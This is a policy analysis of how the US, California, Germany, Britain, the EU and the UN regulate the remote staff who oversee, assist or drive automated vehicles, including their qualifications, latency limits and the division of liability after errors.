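Engineers are trying to handle some conflicts in software. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) presents a layer that evaluates a car's possible paths against the reasons of the people affected, with overtaking as a test case. This could work for questions such as how much room to leave a cyclist when the passenger is in a hurry. It is hard to see how it would decide whether to call the police on a passenger, and a person should probably make that decision anyway.

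### Who has control, and who gets the blame?

Supporters of remote oversight can argue that it restores human agency. Without it, a car that can't interpret a scene has only its software to rely on, and a passenger in trouble has nobody to talk to. For example, a remote agent called 911 after a Waymo hit a girl in Santa Monica. Santoni de Sio and colleagues suggest that a remote operator might relieve drivers of tasks they haven't been taught, although the operator's tasks could be new and more complex.

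Experience in other industries supports this only partly. Calvert and colleagues conclude from aviation and shipping that automated vehicles need control centres to back them up. But they also cite an accident rate for unmanned aircraft about 100 times that of piloted general aircraft, which they blame mainly on poorly designed controls and displays. The two kinds of aircraft do different work, so that ratio can't be applied to cars. Calvert and colleagues also describe a review of 100 shipping accidents, in which the reviewers judged that autonomous ships would run aground less often but that groundings and fires would do more damage with nobody on board to deal with them. A sleeping passenger presents a similar problem, because the person who notices is too far away to help.

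Even when remote oversight works, most of the human control it restores goes to the company's staff. The passenger gains someone to appeal to, which is valuable, but that person works for the company and follows its protocols.

The opposite argument is that remote oversight moves control to the company but leaves the blame with an individual. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the individual's position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the term for drivers who face blame, and possibly legal liability, for something they could not control.

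Drivers who supervise Tesla's software expect to take the blame when it fails, although Tesla wrote it. Suryana and colleagues cite several studies in which people held such drivers disproportionately responsible for crashes, even when the system left them little chance to react. A Level 3 driver who needs 26 seconds to take over but gets only ten would be in a similar position. The law can change who is liable, and Britain now protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but this protection doesn't help that person react faster.

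It fits remote assistants less well. A Waymo agent who gives a wrong answer to a badly designed prompt can lose their certification, at least until they retrain. But federal investigators have directed their questions to Waymo rather than the agent, and California also sends its notices of noncompliance to the company.

The argument is weakest for passengers, who have given up control but aren't expected to answer for the car's driving. For most people that is a fair exchange, much like taking an ordinary taxi. The teenagers in San Mateo got into trouble for their own behaviour, not for how the car drove.

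Both arguments tend to assume that the human could make a difference, and critics often say that oversight rules assume this without evidence. A rule can require a person to watch, approve or intervene, and everyone can then call that person a safeguard without checking whether they catch any errors. The Tesla interviews give this criticism some support, because drivers knew their duty and still let their attention drift. Calvert and colleagues quote ship operators who described supervising an automatic positioning system as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

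Records of behaviour can't fully settle the question. In simulator experiments, Suryana found that driving data could capture some aspects of tracking but could not show whether the tracing condition was met. A sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, and a log can record that a remote agent clicked "No", but neither shows that the person understood what was at stake.

In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, Suryana claims that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. Doctoral candidates in the Netherlands write such propositions to provoke debate, so this is not an experimental result. If it is even roughly right, operators in remote centres may not keep feeling responsible, because many of the requests they handle are routine.

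A lack of published evidence doesn't prove that oversight fails, and remote staff may well prevent many problems that never make the news. But the companies have the records to show this and could publish them. They could also publish simpler figures for passengers, such as how long a car usually takes to stop after someone taps "Pull over".

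## What do US rules require of remote staff?

In the United States, NHTSA sets federal standards for a car's equipment and design, while states license drivers and write traffic laws. California also decides which companies may run driverless cars on its public roads, but it can't waive the federal requirement for a steering wheel. In July 2026, NHTSA's head said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending that requirement for driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

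A remote assistant doesn't fit well into either half of this arrangement, because the assistant isn't part of the car and, by the industry's definition, isn't driving it. NHTSA could probably regulate how a car behaves when it loses its connection, since that is a matter of design. Whether the assistant needs a licence looks more like a question for a state. The California DMV has been careful about this boundary and cut back a proposed rule on indicators inside the car because requirements for vehicle equipment and design fall to NHTSA.

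Remote work also crosses state lines. In the Austin school bus case, an agent in Michigan who worked for a California company advised a car on a Texas road. If a company's agents answer requests from several states, it has to train them all to the strictest state's rules or send each request to someone who qualifies for that state.

NHTSA can still address remote work indirectly, because it investigates safety defects in cars already on the road. It could arguably treat software that acts on an unreliable "No" from remote staff as defective. But an investigation comes after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't set qualifications for the staff.

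### California's two kinds of remote worker

California's older rules, shown in the DMV's marked-up draft from January 2026, had a single role, the "remote operator". This was a licensed person who "engages and monitors" the car, can talk to the passengers and might also be able to drive it. The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 replace this role with two, the remote driver and the remote assistant, and neither definition includes monitoring. The change matches how companies such as Waymo work.

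The table follows the adopted text of the California DMV's testing rules. The California DMV's deployment rules apply the same requirements to commercial service.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time | Gives information or advice, revises the car's goals, or alerts the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition |
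| State permit | Required, and the company must name each driver to the DMV | None |
| Driver's licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash with an injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction or suspension in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Company trains, tests and certifies the person for each kind of task | Company trains, tests and certifies the person for each kind of request |
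| Stopping the car | Must be able to | Must be able to |
| Fatigue | Company must describe the risks and how it will reduce them; working-hours limits for heavy vehicles | No requirement |

A background paper from the California State Assembly describes the driving-record rule as no points at all, but the adopted text allows one.

The company does nearly all the checking of remote assistants. It designs the course, sets the test and issues the certificate, and the DMV doesn't test anyone itself. The company must keep a list of each assistant's licence number and the requests they may answer. It must also send the DMV the new course outline after any significant change.

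Every remote assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. This power gives the assistant control of the car in at least one respect, despite the industry's phrase "advice, not control". During a traffic stop or inspection, the assistant must also obey the police and may not set the car moving until an officer directs it.

Remote drivers of heavy commercial vehicles must follow the same working-hours rules as truck drivers, generally up to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift, and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. Remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit on their hours, even though a taxi driver in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving, according to the State Assembly.

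The working-hours limit also doesn't cover assistants who support trucks. Aurora told Senator Markey's office that its driverless trucks can't be driven remotely and that its specialists, all employees in the United States, only provide information and advice. The limit therefore wouldn't apply to them. Assistants may still face difficult decisions, such as helping to choose a new route for a driverless truck when a road is closed. California forbids them to rely only on consumer maps such as Google Maps, which may not show where a heavy truck can legally go. But its remote-staff rules would allow an assistant to help make that choice in the fifteenth hour of a shift.

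### What the industry's comments changed

The DMV first proposed a permit for assistants as well. Companies objected that assistants don't perform the dynamic driving task, and that permits exist so the state can monitor driving records. In its statement of reasons, the DMV agreed and added that individual permits would be a burden because assistants often join and leave companies.

The companies' argument about driving records is reasonable, since someone with two speeding tickets may be very good at judging whether a bus has its lights on. Their argument about staff turnover is weaker, because the test drivers who sit in automated cars can also change jobs, and California still requires a permit for each of them. The DMV could have kept a register of assistants without checking their driving records.

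The DMV also softened the definition of an assistant. Under the final text, assistants alert the ADS that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, whereas earlier wording had them "provide a command" to reach one. The change is smaller than it seems, because assistants must still be able to stop the car.

More importantly, the DMV dropped a proposed requirement for companies to specify how fast they would respond to a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, how many people would respond and where those people would be. It reasoned that support varies between operating areas. The DMV can still request information about particular incidents. Companies applying to run driverless cars must describe their remote response times and their average and maximum latency, but they don't automatically have to disclose where their remote staff are.

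### Does a foreign driving licence count?

California's adopted rules require remote staff to have a "valid driver's license" but don't specify that it must come from the United States. The DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that a licence from another country is valid, so remote staff can work abroad. Waymo can therefore keep using assistants in the Philippines who have only a Philippine licence.

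Employing a remote driver abroad would be harder. The company would have to show that the driver had no more than one violation point under California's system, but the rules contain no method for converting a Philippine driving record into California points. The company would also have to enrol the driver in the DMV's Employer Pull Notice programme, which alerts employers to changes in a driver's record. It isn't clear how well these alerts would work for offences committed in Manila.

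A remote assistant with a foreign licence may not have been tested on California traffic law. The state's required training covers the ADS, the tools and when to escalate a problem, but the rules don't explicitly mention traffic law. Companies must assess whether a person is ready for each type of request, and a good assessment would include the relevant law. Still, a company could argue that an assistant met every listed qualification even if the assistant had never been tested on California's school bus rules.

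Requiring an American licence would only partly solve this, since the Austin agent worked in Michigan and probably had one. A short test on the traffic laws of each state where the cars operate would be better, because assistants in Manila and Michigan could both take it and it would cover what they need to know.

### What federal law adds

There appears to be no federal standard for remote assistance as of December 2026. In February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to companies that there was no minimum standard for latency and that Florida was the only state requiring remote operators to be in the United States. In July, the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules could affect remote staff without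 mentioning them. For instance, a rule against passing stopped school buses would apply whether the software or a remote worker made the mistake.

The most relevant federal proposal is the bill on remote staff that Senator Markey's office (2026) promised on 31 March, but it is unclear whether he has introduced it.

Two other federal bills are narrower. The AV Safety Data Act would make NHTSA require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries to people such as pedestrians and cyclists. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it in the House in July 2025, and Senator Markey introduced it in the Senate on 29 January 2026, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). The reports would help researchers calculate how often cars get stuck, but the act wouldn't set qualifications for the staff who help those cars.

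Mullin also introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July 2026. Supporters say it would create national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Those standards might include how quickly remote staff must respond to a firefighter. Neither of Mullin's bills is known to have moved past introduction.

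### Would stricter rules help?

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey fears remote agents, particularly those overseas, could create safety, national security and privacy risks. Waymo's point that the network matters more than distance is a good answer to the complaint about delay, but it doesn't address enforcement. American investigators can visit an office in Michigan and question its staff, while in Manila they would depend much more on the company's cooperation or on the Philippine authorities.

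Companies may also find it easier to keep alert people on duty overseas than on an American night shift. When it is 3 am in San Francisco in winter, it is 7 pm in Manila. To keep that benefit, California could allow foreign offices on the condition that the company agrees to inspections and makes staff available for interviews.

Latency limits make most sense for remote driving, and they should depend on speed. Suppose a regulator decided that a car may travel no more than 2 metres during one round trip of the signal. The limit would be

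maximum round-trip latency = 2 metres ÷ speed.

If a car may travel no more than 2 metres during the delay, latency can be about 450 ms at 10 mph, 150 ms at 30 mph and 75 ms at 60 mph. The 2 metres is an invented figure, but a single latency limit for all speeds would be either needlessly strict for a car creeping out of a junction or far too loose on a highway.

A limit on transmission delay would do little for remote assistance, because the person helping usually takes much longer to think. Senator Markey's office more usefully suggests that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter remote-assistance safeguards than one with a safety driver. California does this to some extent by requiring a description of remote operations only for driverless testing and for deployment.

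Staffing ratios are easy to enforce but hard to set. California's adopted rules let a company decide how many assistants to have available, but require it to explain how it decides. SB 1246, the California bill with a ratio of one remote worker to three robotaxis, also included civil penalties for violating its remote-staff rules, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee heard the bill on 21 April, and the bill's final outcome is unclear.

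Washington, DC is considering a more flexible approach. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill, dated 9 November 2026, that would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set the ratio, limit remote operators' hours and require them to have a driver's licence. The bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 cars. A company of that size would need 67 people on duty at three cars per person, compared with five at Waymo's approximate ratio in February. The department's choice of ratio would therefore largely determine what a robotaxi service costs to run.

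A limit on waiting times would make more sense than either ratio. If a company had to answer, say, 95% of its cars' requests within 20 seconds, including during a blackout, it could meet the target with more staff, better software or fewer cars. The companies' usual objection to ratios, that improving software reduces the need for people, wouldn't apply.

The case for a new rule is strongest in reporting. California used to collect disengagement reports, which counted every time a test car's automation was switched off, even as a routine precaution. The industry opposed expanding them, and the DMV agreed that they gave little insight into safety. The DMV now collects data on crashes, immobilised cars and certain system failures, as well as hard braking during tests. These data better measure whether the car works, but they do little to reveal bad advice from remote staff. If the Austin incident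 had happened in California, there would have been no crash, immobilised car or test driver takeover to report.

May Mobility objects that intervention counts are not comparable, which is fair if one company's cars request help at every set of cones and another's only when they are stuck. Counting mistakes instead would avoid much of this problem. Companies could review a random sample of remote staff's answers, report how many were wrong and how many of those the ADS acted on, and let the regulator check some of the recordings. They would still have to agree on what counts as a wrong answer, but that should be easy in clear cases, such as a school bus with flashing lights.

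### An assistant in Manila gives the wrong answer

Suppose a robotaxi in Oakland, California, stops for a school bus, and its software sends a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus's signals are active. The assistant, who is in Manila and has a Philippine driving licence, answers "No". The robotaxi drives past the bus and injures a child.

Under the California DMV's definitions, the car was in autonomous mode throughout because the automated driving system was performing the dynamic driving task. The remote assistant was never its driver and gets no ticket. A police officer can issue the company a notice of noncompliance, and any DMV penalty would apply to the company's permit.

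Removing an assistant from duty is mostly up to the company. The rules require it to remove anyone who "no longer meets the eligibility requirements", but an assistant who gives a wrong answer still has their licence and training, so the mistake alone doesn't make them ineligible. They become ineligible if the company withdraws their certification, which Waymo says it does after mistakes. The company also decides when they have requalified. The DMV has no individual permit to revoke, so it can act against an assistant only through the employer.

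The child's family would most likely sue the company. Under ordinary American negligence law, employers are usually liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work. But a business is often not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, and California lets companies use contractors as remote assistants. A company might therefore argue that the contractor who runs the Manila office should pay.

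That argument wouldn't defeat the family's case, because the company also chose the prompt, the training and how the software would use the answer. If the company let the car pass a school bus on the basis of one click, its own negligence may be easier to prove than the assistant's. Arguing that the ADS made the final decision wouldn't help much either if the company built the ADS. Where separate companies develop the software, run the fleet and employ the assistants, each can blame the others, and it is unclear how a court would divide the damages between them.

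The family could also sue the assistant personally. But a California court would first have to decide whether it had jurisdiction over someone who may never have been to the state, and collecting the money in the Philippines would be slow and probably not worth the cost. The California DMV requires companies with deployed cars to show that they can pay court judgments for crashes their vehicles cause. This makes the family more likely to be paid if it wins, but it doesn't settle who was at fault.

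The law is least clear if the worker in Manila steered the car past the bus instead of answering a question. The car would not have been in autonomous mode, because the ADS was not driving. It wouldn't have been in "conventional mode" either, because the DMV uses that term only when someone in the driver's seat controls the car. Since notices of noncompliance cover only violations in autonomous mode, the officer might not be able to issue one. The remote driver seems to meet the definition of a "driver" and could perhaps get an ordinary traffic ticket, but it would have to be delivered in Manila. California could close this gap by extending the notices to remotely driven cars.

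## How do Germany, the United Kingdom and other countries assign the duty to oversee?

German law requires remote drivers to be in the country, so the remote driver in Manila whom California's rules did not cover could not lawfully drive a car in Germany from there. Separate German rules give legal duties to the individuals who supervise driverless cars without steering them. Britain plans to give the equivalent duties to licensed companies.

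### A responsible person for every driverless car

The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) proposed moving driverless cars from testing into regular service. The resulting rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, Gesetze im Internet), which parliament last amended in May 2026. They allow driverless cars in approved areas if each car has a Technical Supervision, which is a person, not a department.

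If a German robotaxi stops behind a double-parked van and could pass it only by crossing a solid line, it may not do so without a supervisor's approval. It must first enter a minimal risk condition, which in German law means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a way past the van and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the manoeuvre.

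German law requires a human decision whenever an automated car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. Motional's staff approve plans in much the same way, but they follow a procedure the company chose.

If the car can't handle a situation for another reason, such as a fault in its perception, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the car again carries out by itself. The car must first check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. German law makes this check a condition of operating, whereas the American companies describe a similar one as part of their design.

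That filter works only if the car recognises the danger, which is the weakness the Austin school bus case exposed. However, under German law the supervisor's duty to approve a manoeuvre applies only if the data allow the supervisor to assess the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. A supervisor who can't tell whether a bus has its lights on therefore has no duty to let the car go. A prompt that offers only "yes" and "no" would fit this rule badly, because the supervisor could not answer that the situation is unclear.

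The supervisor can also deactivate the car's autonomous driving at any time, and must do so immediately when the car signals that it is necessary. The car must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, so it does not keep rolling without a driver. Passengers can also deactivate autonomous driving. The 2021 bill gave this power only to the Technical Supervision until a committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, added passengers.

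### Why the supervisor doesn't have to watch

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to manage its journey without permanent monitoring by the Technical Supervision. The supervisor therefore does not have to watch the car constantly, and a car that is safe only while someone watches it does not qualify.

A company that tests a driverless car on public roads, by contrast, needs a Technical Supervision who is on site and monitors the car permanently. Germany therefore requires constant human monitoring while the car's abilities are still in doubt, and drops that requirement once the authorities have approved the car. This is sensible because people are bad at supervising automation for long periods, but it makes safety depend heavily on the approval.

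When a car stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take any steps needed to protect traffic. A second set of rules, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), also requires the supervisor to investigate why the car stopped and whether it needed to, and to record the result, before letting it continue.

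This could be a lot of work in a large fleet. If each of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout had counted as a minimal risk condition, and each investigation had taken two minutes, the supervisors would have needed 53 hours in total. Under the German rules, if a stopped car endangers or obstructs traffic, the company must remove it immediately and can investigate afterwards from the stored data. But the rules don't set a limit in minutes, so a dispatcher would find it harder to prove a slow response in Germany than in California.

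Germany also requires a driverless car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio connection to the Technical Supervision. This is a reasonable precaution for a single car, because without the connection nobody could approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the car. But if a mobile network failed across a city, every car that depended on it would have to stop at the same time. A backup network would help if it didn't fail for the same reason.

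### Engineers and their helpers

Germany requires far more of a Technical Supervision than California requires of a remote assistant. The person needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering. They also need training from the car's manufacturer, the right class of driving licence and a driving record with no more than three penalty points.

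An engineering qualification helps a supervisor work out why a car has stopped, but not judge whether children are about to cross the road. The rules partly allow for this. If the car's keeper (the person or company that runs it) agrees, a supervisor may use helpers who have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of an engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train these helpers at least once a year and give them a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Anyone who approves manoeuvres needs a driving licence.

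One engineer could therefore be responsible for a team of helpers who respond to the cars' requests. The section on qualifications sets no maximum number of helpers or cars. But the keeper has to show that someone can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the cars at all times, and the authority must withdraw approval for the area if the keeper can no longer guarantee this. Understaffing could therefore shut down the whole service, although the rules don't define how long a car may wait for a response.

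Bitkom, the German digital industry association, calls in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) for a more practical form of Technical Supervision as services grow. It also wants one federal body, rather than different state authorities, to approve operating areas. A single approval procedure would probably save companies time without weakening oversight. Relaxing the supervisor's duties would need better evidence, because Germany has little experience of large driverless fleets.

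Liability is clearer in Germany than in the Californian example. If a supervisor wrongly approves a manoeuvre and the car injures a child, the family can claim from the keeper under German road traffic law without proving fault. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the Technical Supervision. The supervisor can be personally liable too, but only for their own fault, because the law does not treat them as the driver.

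### Germany's five-year trial of remote driving

A separate ordinance has allowed people in Germany to drive vehicles remotely since 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. The final text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), covers cars, buses and lorries, whether or not they can drive themselves. Companies could also use individual exemptions under older rules, but the ordinance takes priority from 1 January 2027.

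Each vehicle needs a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a state authority must approve the area where it will operate. The keeper must also commission independent research into the effects on traffic and on the remote driver. Reports are due every year during the research, and a final report is due 36 months after the vehicle is registered. For a vehicle registered after November 2027, the final report would come after the ordinance had expired, so most of the evidence for a permanent law will have to come from vehicles registered earlier.

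The ordinance sets a limit on latency that covers the whole loop except the driver's reaction time:

time from camera to screen + time from controls to vehicle ≤ 0.2 seconds.

This is a round-trip figure. It includes the time needed to display the complete picture, which a measurement of the network alone might leave out. If the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver has to slow down safely to

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 seconds ÷ measured latency.

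For example, at 50 km/h a vehicle travels 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If latency rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h to cover the same distance during the delay. If latency stays at 0.25 seconds, the system repeats the calculation, and the permitted speed would fall to 32 km/h and then to about 26. A brief disturbance therefore slows the vehicle only a little, but a connection that remains slow brings it down towards walking pace.

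Germany lets remote drivers go up to 80 km/h (about 50 mph), five times the speed Tesla allows its remote operators. At that speed, a vehicle travels 4.44 metres during the 0.2-second delay that Germany permits. A rule limiting this distance to 2 metres would require latency of no more than 90 milliseconds at 80 km/h. The German limit is easier to meet, but it lets the vehicle travel farther during the delay at high speeds, when a crash would be most severe.

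The ordinance requires equipment intended to compensate for this. Every vehicle needs automatic emergency braking, and vehicles used on the motorway also need lane-keeping assistance. A remotely driven car must show its driver a 210-degree view ahead, and the driver can't switch off the sound from the street. The control station must check the driver's breath for alcohol before work and their attention during it. If the driver leaves the seat or the connection fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering others.

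These measures address a drunk, distracted or disconnected driver. They would do less about an obstacle the cameras can't see, such as the tree stump a Tesla operator hit in Houston.

The driver must be at least 21, have held a European licence for the right type of vehicle for three years, and meet the medical standards for carrying passengers. They may drive only one vehicle at a time and must follow the rules on driving hours. They must be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, whereas California allows contractors, at least as remote assistants.

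Bird & Bird's *Germany* points out that the employment rule prevents private car owners from hiring an outside company to drive them home, which the law firm sees as the loss of a useful business. The rule makes responsibility simpler, because the keeper who answers for the vehicle also trains and employs the driver. But it places heavy duties on keepers such as car-sharing firms and hauliers, who may understand the technology less well than its supplier. Licensing the supplier would also make one company responsible.

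Passengers get an emergency switch that ends the remote drive and makes the vehicle bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must also show them whenever someone is driving it remotely, which tells them more than most robotaxi passengers know about the people helping their car.

### When the driver isn't there

The ordinance treats a remote driver as the vehicle's legal driver whenever they are controlling it or should be. That closes the gap in the Manila example, because police know whom to fine and a German court can easily reach that person. The keeper is liable for a crash even if they were not at fault, and the remote driver is also liable unless they show that they were not at fault. The keeper's insurance must cover the remote driver's liability.

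However, treating someone in an office as an ordinary driver gives them duties that are hard to perform remotely. Bird & Bird asks how a remote driver is supposed to put out a warning triangle, secure a load or wait at the scene of an accident. The ordinance requires a safety plan for duties that assume a driver is in the vehicle, so a company could send staff to the scene. It would still be better if the traffic rules specified which duties a colleague can perform, so that remote drivers don't have to guess.

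The division of liability after a technical failure is also unsettled. Suppose the picture freezes and the car hits a cyclist. The driver would have a good defence, and the keeper would have to compensate the cyclist. The keeper might then argue with the equipment supplier and the mobile network operator about who should bear the cost.

More fundamentally, the ordinance's legal basis is in doubt. It relies on a power to make temporary exceptions for experiments, and the conference of Germany's transport ministers considered that power unsuitable in October 2024. According to Bird & Bird, the power can be used only if the ordinance prevents risks to road safety, and transmission delays make it questionable whether it does. The trial could help answer that question, but only if enough vehicles take part.

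### Britain has passed its law but not yet switched it on

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides self-driving journeys in Great Britain into those with a user-in-charge and those without. A user-in-charge is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to drive while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. Under section 47, that person is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the authorities hold responsible the company behind the self-driving feature, known in the Act as the authorised self-driving entity.

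The immunity has limits. A user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car signals them to. Once the time allowed for this runs out, the immunity no longer covers how the car is driving. A defendant who relies on the immunity in a criminal case must also prove that they qualify. This is awkward for a private motorist because the company is likely to hold the best evidence that the feature was engaged.

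The Act's protection is worth having because it keeps people from being blamed for driving they had no duty to control. But a short takeover deadline would make slower drivers criminally responsible again before they had regained control.

If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The operator is an organisation, so it may divide the work among many people. This suits remote assistance, in which one person writes the prompts, another answers them and a manager decides how many staff to employ. A German supervisor has a clearer personal duty to understand the car, but less power than the operator over the staffing and software that shape their decisions. Germany reduces this problem by making the vehicle's keeper guarantee that the supervisor's work gets done.

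Under Britain's Act, too, a vehicle does not travel autonomously if an individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A company therefore couldn't make an unsafe car qualify as self-driving by having remote staff watch it, ready to brake.

Most of this does not yet apply. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles. As of December 2026, no vehicle is authorised, so the immunity for the person in charge of one does not yet protect anyone.

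The UK government is still working out the details. It gathered evidence until 5 March on subjects including user-in-charge requirements and operator licences, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport closes consultation on developing automated vehicles regulatory framework* (2026). A consultation closed on 9 September on ten draft safety principles, which are meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

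Permits for passenger services came first. This part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). A few provisions, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and 10 and section 93* (2026), did not take effect then. Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026).

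The pilot scheme is the first lawful way to run self-driving vehicles in Great Britain without a safety driver, as Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance* explains. The vehicle must be approved and on the government's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and the company needs a permit if it carries passengers. In April the minister Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, promised independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement. The short permits let the government correct mistakes before the permanent system starts, which is a good reason to collect data on remote staff during the pilots.

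From 7 January 2027, new UK rules will restrict how companies market automated vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). This could matter for oversight, because a driver who wrongly thinks a car drives itself may stop watching the road.

### What the Law Commission advised on remote driving

The 2024 Act is about vehicles that drive themselves. The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, advised the government separately on remote driving in February 2023. It found that no British rule expressly required a driver to be inside the vehicle. Companies could therefore argue that remote driving was already legal, although older rules about proper control and a full view of the road made this uncertain.

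As a short-term measure, the Commission recommended that the government prohibit remote driving from beyond the line of sight without a safety driver in the vehicle, unless a company obtained special permission by showing that its system was safe. As a permanent measure, it recommended that Parliament create a licensing scheme for remote-driving companies, but the 2024 Act did not create one.

Like the German ordinance, the advice would rule out driving from abroad, because British police and courts would struggle to enforce the law against someone in another country.

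The Commission would hold remote drivers responsible for their own bad driving, but not for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment. It would also let victims, such as a cyclist hit when the remote driver's video froze, receive compensation without proving who was at fault or waiting for the companies to settle their dispute. Germany protects victims in a similar way by making the vehicle's keeper liable, but the British advice is more explicit about protecting the remote driver.

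### European rules for the vehicle

The European Union mainly regulates the vehicles manufacturers sell and leaves their operation on the road to member states. Its Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation allows for a "remote intervention operator" but does not require one. If a vehicle's design relies on such an operator, the manufacturer must include the operator in its safety concept.

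A remote intervention operator may activate or deactivate the ADS, request a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator may request that the ADS move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h (about 4 mph). This resembles Waymo's 2 mph tool for moving a car off a fast road. The operator may not drive, and the ADS must perform the dynamic driving task throughout, so approval under this regulation gives a company no right to drive the vehicle remotely.

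Germany now accepts these European type-approvals, which can replace the German permit for the vehicle. The government proposed the change in January 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026), and parliament adopted the bill on 26 March (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The car must still meet Germany's own technical conditions, including those for its Technical Supervision, and stay within an approved area. A car designed without any remote operator could therefore have a valid European approval and still be unable to run in Germany.

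The EU's AI Act might seem to spell out the duty to oversee. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. An ADS seems an obvious example of a high-risk system because it can put lives at risk.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to most type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, including the vehicle type-approval laws, from most of the Act's requirements. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for automated vehicles. This avoids giving manufacturers two overlapping sets of safety rules, and it means nobody can rely on Article 14 today to demand a remote supervisor for a robotaxi.

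The exclusion concerns the vehicle, so it may not cover all the software in a control centre. The AI Act separately classes as high-risk some systems that evaluate workers or assign them tasks based on their behaviour. A program that scored remote assistants on speed and accuracy might fall into that category, even though the car they were helping did not.

### What the United Nations leaves to each country

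The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty that many European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment in force since July 2022, an automated driving system (ADS) counts as meeting this requirement if it complies with the applicable technical rules and the country's own law on operation. A government can therefore allow driverless cars without legally treating someone as the driver. The amendment doesn't specify who should oversee these cars, so the German and British approaches can both comply with the convention.

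UN negotiators have also drafted global technical rules for ADS. They scheduled a June 2026 vote on two texts, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one that can also work for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A UN regulation adopted in June normally takes effect around the following January, so even if the vote succeeded, the approval version would not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

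The drafts require manufacturers to manage safety systematically, present a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after sale. They could improve remote oversight indirectly, because a manufacturer whose safety case depends on a remote assistant would have to justify that reliance. Countries would still have to decide who must respond when a car needs help and how many people a company should employ.

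### Japan and China keep a person closer to the car

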